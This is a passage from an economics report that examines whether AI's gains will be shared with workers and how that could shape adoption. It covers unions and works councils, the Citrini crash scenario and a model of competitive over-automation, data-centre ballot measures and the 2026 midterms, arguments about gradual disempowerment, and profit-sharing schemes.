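Works councils, which German employees elect to represent them at a workplace, have legal rights over some new technology. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) found that workplaces with a council had less digital technology than otherwise similar workplaces without one. But where a lot of the work was physically demanding, councils seemed to encourage the technology, presumably because it reduced the strain on workers. Across Europe, Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini (2023) found that workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data analysis. Both studies mostly compare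 workplaces that may differ in other ways.

American evidence is less favourable to unions. Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian (2017) compared firms where unions narrowly won a recognition vote with firms where they narrowly lost, and found about 9 per cent fewer patents three years after a win. American unions usually bargain with one firm at a time, often in a hostile atmosphere, which makes hold-up more likely than when workers sit on a German board.

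### What knowledge workers have to bargain with

Workers won a share of the gains from automation when a strike would cost the employer a lot and the employer could not quickly replace them. Few knowledge workers are in that position. If claims staff went on strike, for example, an insurer could let claims wait for a week or send them to another office. Strikes also become less effective as AI does more of the work. The AI agents that now handle much of Salesforce's customer support would keep working during a strike.

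Most of these workers are not unionised. About 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and the share is far lower in finance and professional services. Quitting worked at Ford, but it is a weaker threat when firms are hiring fewer people. Experienced staff still have some individual leverage if nobody has written down what they know.

Dockworkers and writers also bargained with nearly all the competing employers at once, so no shipping company or studio could undercut the rest by refusing to pay. An accountancy firm that shares its savings with its workers could be undercut by rivals that lower their fees instead. But wide bargaining coverage may not be enough, since roughly two thirds of Danish employees belong to unions and chatbots have had no detectable effect on their pay.

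That may be because there are few gains to share yet. Over the five years to March 1913, Ford's profits averaged 118 per cent of its tangible assets, and the shipping companies saved about $200 million under their first agreement. Most firms that use AI in offices cannot point to such gains. Chip makers can, but accountants and lawyers generally work for other firms.

Employers could afford the dock and newspaper deals because they could keep every protected worker and not replace those who left. That condition is the easiest to meet today, since firms that adopt AI are already hiring fewer beginners while keeping their experienced staff. A similar agreement would protect older accountants but do nothing for young people who want to enter the profession.

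Some knowledge workers get their leverage from the law rather than a union. The US Copyright Office does not register works written entirely by AI, so a studio that wants to own the copyright in its scripts needs human authors. Auditors must sign accounts and doctors must sign prescriptions, and their employers cannot automate the signature. This leverage belongs mostly to senior people and lasts only as long as lawmakers keep the requirement.

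## Could automation destroy the spending that firms depend on?

Even employers that face no threat of strikes depend on workers as customers. If most firms replace staff with AI, they may together lose more in sales than they save on wages. Many people conclude from this that automation without a return on labour must defeat itself.

Henry Ford could not have recovered the cost of his five-dollar day by selling cars to his own workers, although one popular account holds that he raised pay so that they could afford them. If his workers had spent all of the extra $10 million on Model Ts, the company would have got the money back but would still have had to pay for building the cars. In practice most of the money went to landlords, grocers and other businesses, which gained customers without paying the higher wages.

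Layoffs have the same effect in reverse. The firm that cuts jobs keeps the whole saving on wages, while most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Economists call this a demand externality. (An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on somebody other than the person who causes it.)

### From smart machines to a market sell-off

In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff model an economy where machines do the work of young people with little training and raise the pay of older, skilled ones. The young then save less, so the next generation has less capital to work with and earns even less. Sachs and Kotlikoff reached a similar result with Seth Benzell and Guillermo LaGarda in *Robots Are Us* (2015), and argued that smart machines can undermine demand for their own output. The damage in these models builds up over decades because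 it comes through lower saving by each generation.

Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a much faster version on 22 February 2026. Its essay, which the investor Alap Shah co-wrote, is written as a memo from June 2028, in which unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38 per cent from its peak.

In Citrini's (2026) scenario, firms lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. The former staff spend less, so firms that sell to consumers lose sales and buy AI to protect their profits. Citrini calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the rest of the economy. Firms that sell to other businesses lose sales too. A software company that charges for each user loses 15 per cent of its licences when its clients cut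 15 per cent of their staff, and it responds by cutting its own staff.

Citrini argues that even if unshared gains from AI wrecked the economy, falling sales would not slow the purchase of AI, because firms buy it as a substitute for wages. In this scenario, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its combined spending on the two has fallen by 14 per cent.

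The effect on spending depends heavily on who loses their job. Citrini attributes more than half of US consumer spending to the top tenth of earners, and estimates that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment would cut non-essential spending by 3 to 4 per cent. In its scenario, a product manager's pay falls from $180,000 to $45,000 when she becomes an Uber driver. Savings hide the fall in incomes for two or three quarters, after which lenders start to doubt that Americans can repay their $13 trillion of mortgage debt.

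Citrini presented all this as a scenario, not a prediction, but investors took it seriously. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a LessWrong discussion with the same title as the essay, records that American Express fell by 7.2 per cent on the next trading day, DoorDash by 6.6 per cent and Mastercard by 5.8 per cent, all companies the essay had named. The S&P 500 fell by 1.0 per cent. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly due to a self-published work of fiction.

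### Economists and analysts reply

Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, answered within days with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). His argument relies partly on the accounting rule that consumers, investors, the government and foreigners together buy everything a country produces. If measured output rises, spending by at least one of these groups must rise too, so Flight argues that output cannot boom while demand collapses.

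The rule excludes "Ghost GDP" but not a recession. When firms cannot sell their goods, they produce less, and output and spending fall together. In Citrini's own story, output is shrinking by mid-2027.

Flight's list of conditions is more useful. He argues that AI would reduce spending for long only if adoption sped up a great deal, AI replaced nearly all human labour, computing expanded without limit, investment absorbed hardly any of the profits, and governments did nothing. Some of these conditions are stronger than necessary. Spending slumped after 2007 even though unemployment peaked at only 10 per cent.

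The journalist Josh Barro rejected the memo's premise, writing in *Good Things Are Good* that the memo makes little sense. The economist Brad DeLong agreed in a comment included in Barro's newsletter, complaining that nothing in the memo explains why productivity gains that raise most people's real incomes would make consumption collapse. However, Citrini's point is that most people's real incomes might not rise. Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* begins with equally capable AI and ends with a boom, so the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

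The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a poll of finance experts on whether an AI productivity boom in services would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61 per cent were uncertain, 29 per cent disagreed and 10 per cent agreed. The poll concerned share prices, but the economist Anil Kashyap's objection to the scenario applies to consumer spending too. He said that it has large organisations responding far more quickly than is plausible, and the slow pace at which firms have changed their work so far supports his view.

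Gains could also stay unshared for a long time without a crash. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the Engels' pause in British wages. Allen thinks the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. If he is right, half a century of lagging wages has not destroyed the spending that firms depend on, although households kept it up partly by borrowing.

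### Why each firm automates anyway

If managers can see that they will lose customers by laying off workers, they have a reason to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) conclude in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competition makes this reason too weak. Earlier models, including the one by Benzell et al., left out how one firm's automation affects its rivals' decisions.

The model has identical firms in one sector, each with the same tasks. AI can do each task for less than a worker's wage, and the difference is the cost saving, s. Firms also pay to integrate AI, and each further task is harder to hand over than the last. If a firm automates a share α of its tasks, integration costs it ½kα² per task, where k measures how difficult the work is to hand over.

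Displaced workers replace some of their lost income with new jobs or benefits. The rest of the loss reduces spending, including spending on what this sector sells. The demand lost per automated task, ℓ, is

ℓ = share of pay spent in the sector × share of lost income not replaced × wage

Output stays the same in the basic model, so when customers spend less, the price falls for every firm. With N firms, the one that automates a task loses only ℓ ÷ N in sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Automating slightly more therefore brings it a gain of s − ℓ/N − kα. It stops when this reaches zero, which gives

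a single firm's best choice = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss:

jointly best choice = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3 per task, so automating a task saves 0.7. Workers spend half their pay in the sector, and displaced workers replace 30 per cent of the pay they lose. Each automated task then reduces demand by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.35. With ten firms, each firm bears a tenth of that loss, so if k is 1 it automates 0.7 − 0.035, or 66.5 per cent, of its tasks. The best level for the firms together is 0.7 − 0.35, or 35 per cent.

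The change in profit per task is sα − ℓα − ½kα². At 35 per cent automation, profit rises by 0.061. At 66.5 per cent it rises by 0.012, because integration and lost sales offset almost all the savings on wages. Workers' income, including what displaced workers replace, falls by 47 per cent, compared with 25 per cent at the lower level of automation.

Each firm nevertheless has good reason to automate more. The table gives the change in one firm's profit per task.

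| | Other nine firms automate 35% | Other nine firms automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +0.061 | −0.038 |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +0.111 | +0.012 |

Whatever the others do, the firm earns about 0.05 more by choosing 66.5 per cent. An agreement to stop at 35 per cent would make all ten better off, but each would gain by breaking it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Warning managers about the danger does not help, because every firm in the model already knows exactly what will happen.

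The model comes close to refuting the forecast that AI will stall without a return on labour, because it predicts too much automation. Fear of losing customers stops a firm from automating only if its own share of the lost sales exceeds the saving. With ten firms, that would require AI to cost more than 96.5 per cent of the wage. The model also covers a single period, so firms find out what they have lost only after they have automated.

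Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate 35 per cent, because it would bear all of the lost sales itself. Two firms would each automate 52.5 per cent. With a hundred firms, each would automate nearly 70 per cent, and almost none of the extra profit would be left.

When AI is only moderately cheaper than people, firms can end up poorer than if it had never existed. If AI costs 0.4 instead of 0.3, each firm automates 56.5 per cent of its tasks and its profit per task falls by 0.018. Each firm still does better by automating than by holding back while the others automate.

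### Better AI, lower wages and new jobs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas go on to relax several assumptions, and the table applies their formulas to the ten-firm example.

| Change to the example | Each firm automates | Jointly best |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 66.5% | 35% |
| Wages fall by a fifth | 47.2% | 22% |
| AI produces 20% more per task than a person | about 81% | 35% |
| Owners spend half their profits in the sector | 63.6% | 35% |
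| Displaced workers replace 75% of lost income | 68.8% | 57.5% |
| Displaced workers end up earning 20% more | 71% | 80% |

Lower wages slow automation, as in the price channel, but firms still automate about twice as much as would be best for them as a group. Lower wages also leave people who keep their jobs with less to spend. New competitors do not solve the problem, because they spread the lost sales over more firms.

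More productive AI widens the gap because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals, but when all of them expand, market shares stay the same. If the selling price starts at 1.20 per task, firms in this case end up with less profit than before AI, while their customers get 16 per cent more goods at a price a third lower. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that they understate this gain because they measure welfare in money.

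Spending by owners changes little, because firms count only part of that money too. It doesn't change the level of automation that is best for firms jointly, because owners who buy from their own sector are passing money among themselves.

The share of income that displaced workers replace matters far more. The 30 per cent in the example looks pessimistic. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving workers who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania were still earning about a quarter less several years later, so they had replaced roughly 75 per cent of their income. At that rate the jointly best level rises to 57.5 per cent and most of the gap closes. If displaced people move into better-paid work, layoffs eventually increase spending and firms automate too little. But the loss in the first months without a job can be much larger than a quarter, and AI may keep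 improving at the work that people would move into.

### Where the rest of the money goes

The lower price that hurts firms in the basic model also helps their customers. In the ten-firm example, the price falls from 1.20 to 0.97. Workers can nevertheless buy about a third less of the sector's output, because their income falls by much more than the price. Buyers from outside the sector get the goods that workers no longer buy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas correctly describe the outcome as a loss to both workers and owners, but their total leaves out these outside buyers.

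Outside the model, firms are often slow to cut prices. They cut production and jobs first, so falling prices protect less against a sudden loss of income than against a gradual one.

More seriously, the model ignores what happens to the money that firms spend on automation. Each firm in the example spends about 0.20 per task on AI and 0.22 on integration. The model treats demand from outside the sector as fixed, so none of this money returns as sales. Real AI suppliers pay staff, builders and electricity companies, and much of the cost of integration is pay for the people who do it. If everyone who received the money spent half of it in the sector, as workers do, firms would get back 0.21, nearly all of the 0.23 they lost in sales to workers.

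Citadel Securities put AI investment in the United States at $650 billion a year in early 2026, or 2 per cent of GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that AI has so far affected the economy mainly through spending on software, data and equipment, and that its effects on productivity are slower to appear. This spending could last, because chips go out of date quickly and data centres have to keep replacing them.

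Labour's share of income in nonfarm business fell by about 1.1 percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is around 0.8 per cent of GDP. If workers would have spent 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 50, a rough estimate is that consumer spending falls by about 0.3 per cent of GDP. AI investment would have to grow by roughly a sixth to replace it, and some of that investment is spent abroad because the most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan.

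Exports can also protect a single country, which can sell to foreigners what its own workers cannot afford, but they cannot protect the world as a whole. One country's automation can remove another's customers. Citrini imagines American companies cancelling contracts with India's software industry, which exports more than $200 billion a year, and the rupee falling by 18 per cent. The American companies would keep the savings, while most of the lost spending would be in India.

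### American spending and jobs in late 2026

By late 2026 the United States had not entered the spiral that Citrini describes. Unemployment was 4.28 per cent when Citadel Securities replied to the essay and 4.0 per cent in November, according to HRD America. But hiring had stalled, and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. If each of those people had earned $100,000 and found no other work, the lost pay would be about $21 billion a year, or 0.1 per cent of consumer spending. Goldman also estimates that construction tied to data centres has 319,000 more jobs than its trend would predict. The layoff count leaves out people whom firms never hired, but most of them are young and would not have been earning much yet.

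Automation could destroy the spending that firms depend on only if workers' total purchasing power fell, or grew so slowly that firms could not make up the shortfall elsewhere. Real hourly pay still grew slightly in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even as labour's share of income fell.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the clearest sign of their trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, because cheaper production would normally raise profits. American profits per unit of output have instead risen sharply, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say too few workers have been displaced so far for this sign to appear. They describe the trap as a weakness in the economy that AI could expose.

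Citrini's argument about well-paid households is harder to dismiss, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics used data on income and saving to estimate in 2025 that the top tenth of earners accounted for about half of consumer spending, close to Citrini's figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of what households buy gives a share closer to a quarter. Rich households are hard to survey, so the true share is probably between the two estimates.

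The share also includes money that high earners get from sources other than their jobs. A lawyer with a large portfolio might keep spending after a pay cut, which leaves consumer spending more exposed to the stock market. When technology shares fell sharply in November 2026, Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. A slump that began this way would come from AI earning its owners too little, which is almost the opposite of Citrini's story.

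### Governments, central banks and slumps

Even if automation reduced spending, a government could make up the difference. One participant in the LessWrong discussion wondered why the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could not fix the problem by creating money for households. Others replied that it could but might not. Sending out large sums needs political agreement, and investors have to allow for the chance that agreement comes too late.

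American experience supports both views. In April 2020 unemployment reached almost 15 per cent, yet households' total disposable income rose that spring because federal payments exceeded the pay they had lost. After the financial crisis of 2008 the federal response was smaller, and unemployment stayed above 7 per cent for about five years. Citrini adds that a government that relies on taxing pay would collect less just as more people needed help. The government could borrow or tax profits instead, and borrowing is safer when AI is pushing prices down.

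Such support would weaken the spending channel without giving workers any more of the gains from AI. It might even speed up automation. When a central bank cuts interest rates to fight a slump, it becomes cheaper to build data centres and buy equipment. Payments to households keep up the sales of every firm, including those that have just replaced their staff.

If support came too late, the slump would probably not slow automation much. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018) found that after the recession of 2007 to 2009, employers in the hardest-hit American cities raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more than employers elsewhere, and invested more in computers. A slump could still delay the next generation of AI, because developers such as OpenAI depend on investors to cover their losses. But an insurer that already used AI to write its claims reports would have no reason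 to rehire its claims handlers while sales were falling.

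## Can voters and governments hold back AI that does not benefit them?

In 2026 American voters turned against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, far more than against the use of AI at work. On 3 November they opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). So voters can withdraw the "social permission" to use scarce energy that Nadella spoke of at Davos. But unshared gains would stall AI through politics only if people refused it because they got no share, and if their refusal slowed the use of AI as well as the construction of data centres.

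### What the public can refuse

| What AI needs | Who can refuse it | What a refusal slows |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building permits | Councils, and voters in local ballots | Construction in that town |
| Electricity | Utilities and their regulators | Construction across a region |
| Public contracts | Governments, as customers | Use in schools, hospitals and public offices |
| Limits on legal liability | Legislatures and courts | Use wherever mistakes are expensive |
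| The right to replace staff | Legislatures, through employment and licensing law | Automation of the protected jobs |

An insurer that wants to automate its claims reports can rent computing from almost anywhere, so a ban on data centres in its home town makes no difference. But it can avoid local employment law only by moving the work.

### What people think about who gains

Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) found that 51 per cent of American workers thought AI at work would benefit only or mostly owners and executives, while 6 per cent thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers. Ipsos surveyed 1,533 workers for it in June. Groundwork is a progressive advocacy group, but other polls point the same way. Just Capital (2026) found that 58 per cent of the public wanted companies to spend more than 5 per cent of their AI investment on displaced workers. Only 17 per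 cent of corporate leaders were willing to spend that much, up from 9 per cent in autumn 2025.

In another poll, nearly 60 per cent of Americans, including half of Trump voters, preferred federal help for workers who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for technology firms to outcompete other countries. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* quotes the question, which described the incentives as allowing firms to profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". That wording probably put some people off.

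People are less worried about their own jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found early in 2026 that 41 per cent of employed Americans were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or hours to AI. In the Groundwork survey, 46 per cent of workers with a degree expected AI to improve their job, compared with 19 per cent of those with a high school education. The people who do most knowledge work are therefore among the least likely to expect AI to harm them. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, reports that young adults are the most pessimistic about AI. Firms have also stopped hiring them. But fewer than half of Americans under 25 voted in 2024, compared with about three quarters of those over 65.

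### Does compensation change support?

Polls cannot show whether a share of the gains would win people over, because they ask everyone about the same AI. Experiments that randomly vary what people read come closer. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) gave people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States different information about the costs and benefits of a firm's decision to automate. This information, especially about what happened to prices, affected whether people thought the decision was fair but hardly changed their views on what the government should do.

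*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, a later study by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to choose between scenarios with randomly varied effects on jobs and prices. Support again seemed to depend on prices as well as jobs. If so, firms could make AI acceptable by lowering their prices, without any return on labour.

Offers to help workers adapt may work worst on the people who most need persuading. Borwein et al. surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that those who see AI as a threat prefer policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adjust. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Anelli and co-authors that fits this finding. Workers who watched an AI system do the main task of their own job changed their views on restrictions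 such as an automation tax, but not on ordinary redistribution. Expecting to lose a job can, however, move people slightly towards redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026) finds a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation among some groups of British workers.

The best evidence from real votes concerns trade. Yotam Margalit (2011) compared American counties' votes for president in 2000 and 2004. The incumbent lost more support where workers had lost jobs to foreign competition, but the loss was smaller where the government had approved more of those workers for retraining and income support. Compensation seems to reduce the backlash from voters after layoffs, even if promising it beforehand does little.

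People may also support intervention without acting on it. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the group that read no political message, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. About 43 per cent of everyone surveyed said they would sign an online petition on the subject, but only about 3 per cent signed when given the link. Reading an optimistic or balanced political statement about AI made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had said so little about AI.

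### What the data-centre votes stopped

On 3 November, voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped data centres. Nine of these 40 results have no legal force. The rest include five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums in Maine, and a refusal by voters in Wilmington, Ohio, to rezone four areas of residential land. Voters went against data centres in 46 of the 47 measures decided in 2026 up to mid-November (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, needed only 425 signatures to force a referendum on bonds of up to $50 billion for one project.

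Voters who oppose data centres worry mainly that they will raise electricity prices, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) adds water use and noise, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the results to anger over bills and pollution. These reasons have little to do with labour's share of income, but some people do connect data centres with work. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard focus groups call them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters ask who would benefit from a fast-changing economy.

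Companies can address complaints about data centres' energy costs separately from complaints about job losses. Just Capital found that 73 per cent of corporate leaders support making data-centre operators compensate communities for energy costs. Fewer than a quarter as many would spend a share of AI investment on displaced workers similar to what the public wants. A company could pay a town's extra electricity costs, win its vote and still automate its accountants' work without sharing the gains.

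Local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of US data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to the research project Data Center Watch, and delayed projects made up most of that total. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned after the November election that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity.

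Moratoriums could hurt the companies that build AI without protecting many office jobs. Suppose computing capacity would have grown by 30 per cent in a year, and moratoriums delay 45 per cent of that growth by a year. Capacity then grows by 16.5 per cent and ends the year about a tenth smaller than planned. Computing might become much more expensive, since demand is growing so quickly. But for the 40-minute task that AI could do with $4 of computing and ten minutes of checking, doubling the price of computing would raise the break-even wage only from $8 to $16 an hour, so a firm that pays $60 an hour would still automate it. The shortage would matter more for tasks that use a lot of computing, and for developers training new models.

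### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the 2026 midterms, after a campaign in which candidates of both parties raised AI. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm briefing, lists their themes as job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Of these, only job losses bear on the return on labour.

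Pollsters disagree about how much any of this mattered:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What drove your vote? (Buchanan's firm, after the election) | 1% AI, the lowest of the options |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? (NBC News, October) | 3% AI data centres |
| Were data centres a major factor in your vote? (exit polls) | more than half |

The answers can all be true, because a voter may have one main issue but several major factors in their vote. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities also opposed having a data centre in their own community, including most Republicans, who still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

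It is hard to tell from election results how much AI affected votes. Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Edwards reports that the politicians who had most strongly backed data centres were the most likely to lose. But many of them were probably Republicans in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere, and Reason notes that Democrats who ran advertisements about data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. Hashim concludes in the newsletter Transformer that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

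He does expect the winners to act. He predicts a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards and compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks strict liability for developers or data-centre moratoriums are possible. Such a law would need some Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature. WilmerHale expects oversight of chip exports, military use, cyberattacks and how companies test and monitor their models. These measures could slow AI, but they would not raise an accountant's pay, and a developer could comply with all of them while its customers cut staff. Mamo told Newsweek that nobody yet has robust answers to workers' fears. He mentioned training and possible rules on layoffs, and admitted that it would be hard to prove when AI had caused a job loss.

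### Laws on layoffs, hiring tools and licences

American employment law gives little protection against replacement. In nearly every state an employer can dismiss people without giving a reason, and the federal law on mass layoffs requires large employers to give 60 days' notice but not to get permission. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its layoff form for companies to tick if automation was a cause, and in the first months no company ticked it.

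Laws on hiring software regulate how employers choose people, not how many they need. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and co-authors (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18, partly because the law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools.

Licensing rules restrict replacement more directly. In 2025 Illinois required its community colleges to have a qualified person teach each course and banned AI systems from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work. In California, a health insurer needs a doctor or another qualified professional to decide that treatment is medically unnecessary. Legislators usually defend such rules as protection for patients and students, but the rules also preserve jobs. A ban on AI therapy keeps clinics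 from replacing therapists with AI, but therapists can still lose clients who talk to a general chatbot about their troubles instead.

The clearest recent ruling against replacing a worker with AI came from China. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators found that a company had unlawfully dismissed a map data collector whose job it had given to AI. They reasoned that the company had chosen to automate, so it could not treat the change as an outside event that made the employment contract impossible to carry out. The ruling weakens the argument that protecting workers means losing to China, although one case does not show how often Chinese companies face such limits.

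### Why politics may not stop adoption

The argument about China still has influence in Washington. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them, according to *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). States also compete with one another. Mamo had heard voters' anger but pointed out that parts of the country want the investment.

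When a government refuses AI infrastructure, developers often build it elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for land and power, and lifted the pause in 2022. Meanwhile, developers turned to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, which became one of the region's fastest-growing locations for data centres. Singaporeans could still use the same AI services during the pause. Casey Newton, whose column Newsroom America summarises, warns that AI developers can take data centres to other states or countries.

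Stopping people from using AI is harder still. Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT there for about four weeks in spring 2023, over its handling of personal data and the lack of age checks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, as more people used tools to get round the block.

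Many people also gain a little from AI, as users or customers, while fewer people lose out. The losers may still get their way politically, because small groups with a lot at stake, such as licensed therapists, often organise better than large ones. But a 23-year-old who misses out on an interview because of AI rarely knows the reason, and has no colleagues to organise with.

### If states no longer need workers

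Workers' political power may itself depend on their work being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they run on human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. As AI does more of this work, that reason weakens, even if no AI system rebels and nobody seizes power. One loss of influence can also lead to another, because companies that need fewer staff have more money to spend on politics, and a government that gets its revenue from those companies has less reason to resist them.

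*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Oil has often let governments neglect their people, because the money arrives whether or not people are educated and productive.

Suppose a government collects 80 in tax from pay and 20 from profits, and that spending 10 on schools would raise pay, and the tax on it, by 15 per cent. The spending would bring in 12 in extra tax, more than it cost. If AI changed the mix to 30 from pay and 70 from profits, the same spending would bring in 4.5, and a government that looked only at its budget would stop it. The American government is now close to the first case, since individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from pay.

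If this is right, Nadella's limit is temporary. Failing to share the gains could slow AI while firms and governments still depended on workers, but the limit would weaken as AI improved and there was more to share. Voters would therefore have to act before most of them had lost anything.

One reply to the disempowerment argument is that people can vote whether or not they work. Most retired Americans do no paid work, yet Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older people, take more than a third of federal spending. The residents of Wilmington stopped a rezoning without threatening to strike. Supporters of the argument can answer that the state still depends on the work of pensioners' children, and that data centres still need land. Neither example shows how a government would treat its citizens if hardly anyone's work mattered.

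Evidence on oil is also less clear than the comparison suggests. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil has had this effect only since the 1970s, when governments took control of the oil income. This matters for AI because its profits currently go to companies, which governments can tax but do not own. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. In other countries, oil has done most of its damage by helping dictators stay in power, although Venezuela suggests that democracies are at risk too.

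Kulveit and his co-authors worry that people's votes will count for less as companies and AI systems shape what voters hear and what governments can do. The midterms offer some early evidence against this. The industry-backed network Leading the Future started with about $100 million, and Hashim reports that it lost its only competitive race on election night. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also finds that groups in favour of faster AI won little for their money. But this was one election, and AI companies still receive a far smaller share of national income than the share imagined in the argument.

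People can also lose work because of AI used in a country where they cannot vote. If American companies replace Indian programmers with AI, those programmers have no say in American elections. They can vote in India, but their government has little control over what an American company buys.

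## Which ways of sharing the gains would make a difference?

Profit shares, job guarantees and government payments can each give people part of the gains from AI. Their effect on adoption depends largely on who benefits and whether the benefit varies with what workers or firms do. A payment people receive whatever they do may sustain consumer spending, but it gives a claims handler no reason to reveal how she halved the time a report takes.

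### Profit sharing and employee shares

French law has required firms with more than 100 employees to share exceptional profits with their staff since 1967, and a reform around 1990 extended the duty to firms with more than 50. Elio Nimier-David, David Sraer and David Thesmar (2023) found that labour's share of income rose by 1.8 percentage points at the newly covered firms, while investment and productivity did not change. This is good evidence that a law can raise labour's share without deterring investment. But only less skilled staff gained, while skilled employees' total pay stayed the same. Employers presumably offset the profit share with smaller salary rises for skilled employees, and knowledge workers could expect the same.

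Voluntary schemes seem to do little for firm performance. Ernest O'Boyle, Pankaj Patel and Erik Gonzalez-Mulé (2016) combined studies covering about 57,000 firms and found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance. Even this small correlation may exist only because successful firms are more willing to give employees shares.

Profit sharing gives employees little reason to reveal their know-how because it rewards everybody for one person's idea. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 employees and divides 30 per cent of any gain equally among them. The claims handler's method is worth $1,200 a week to the firm, so she would get 36 cents for revealing it, while keeping it secret gives her free time worth $300. If all 1,000 people revealed a method that good, each would get $360, but anyone who kept quiet would still get nearly all of that plus the $300 in free time. In a team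 of ten that shared its own gains, she would get $36, and colleagues might notice that she finished early. E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet (2014) found that small employee share plans benefited both staff and shareholders at medium-sized American firms, and that the effect weakened as the number of employees grew.

Profit sharing can also affect the price channel if it replaces part of the fixed wage. Martin Weitzman argued in the 1980s that a firm paying $50 an hour plus a share of profits will keep more people than one paying a flat $60, because an extra hour of work costs it little more than $50. In the earlier example of a task that needs $25 of computing, AI saves the firm money only if the wage is above $50. But staff lose pay when profits fall.

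### Job guarantees, retraining and shorter hours

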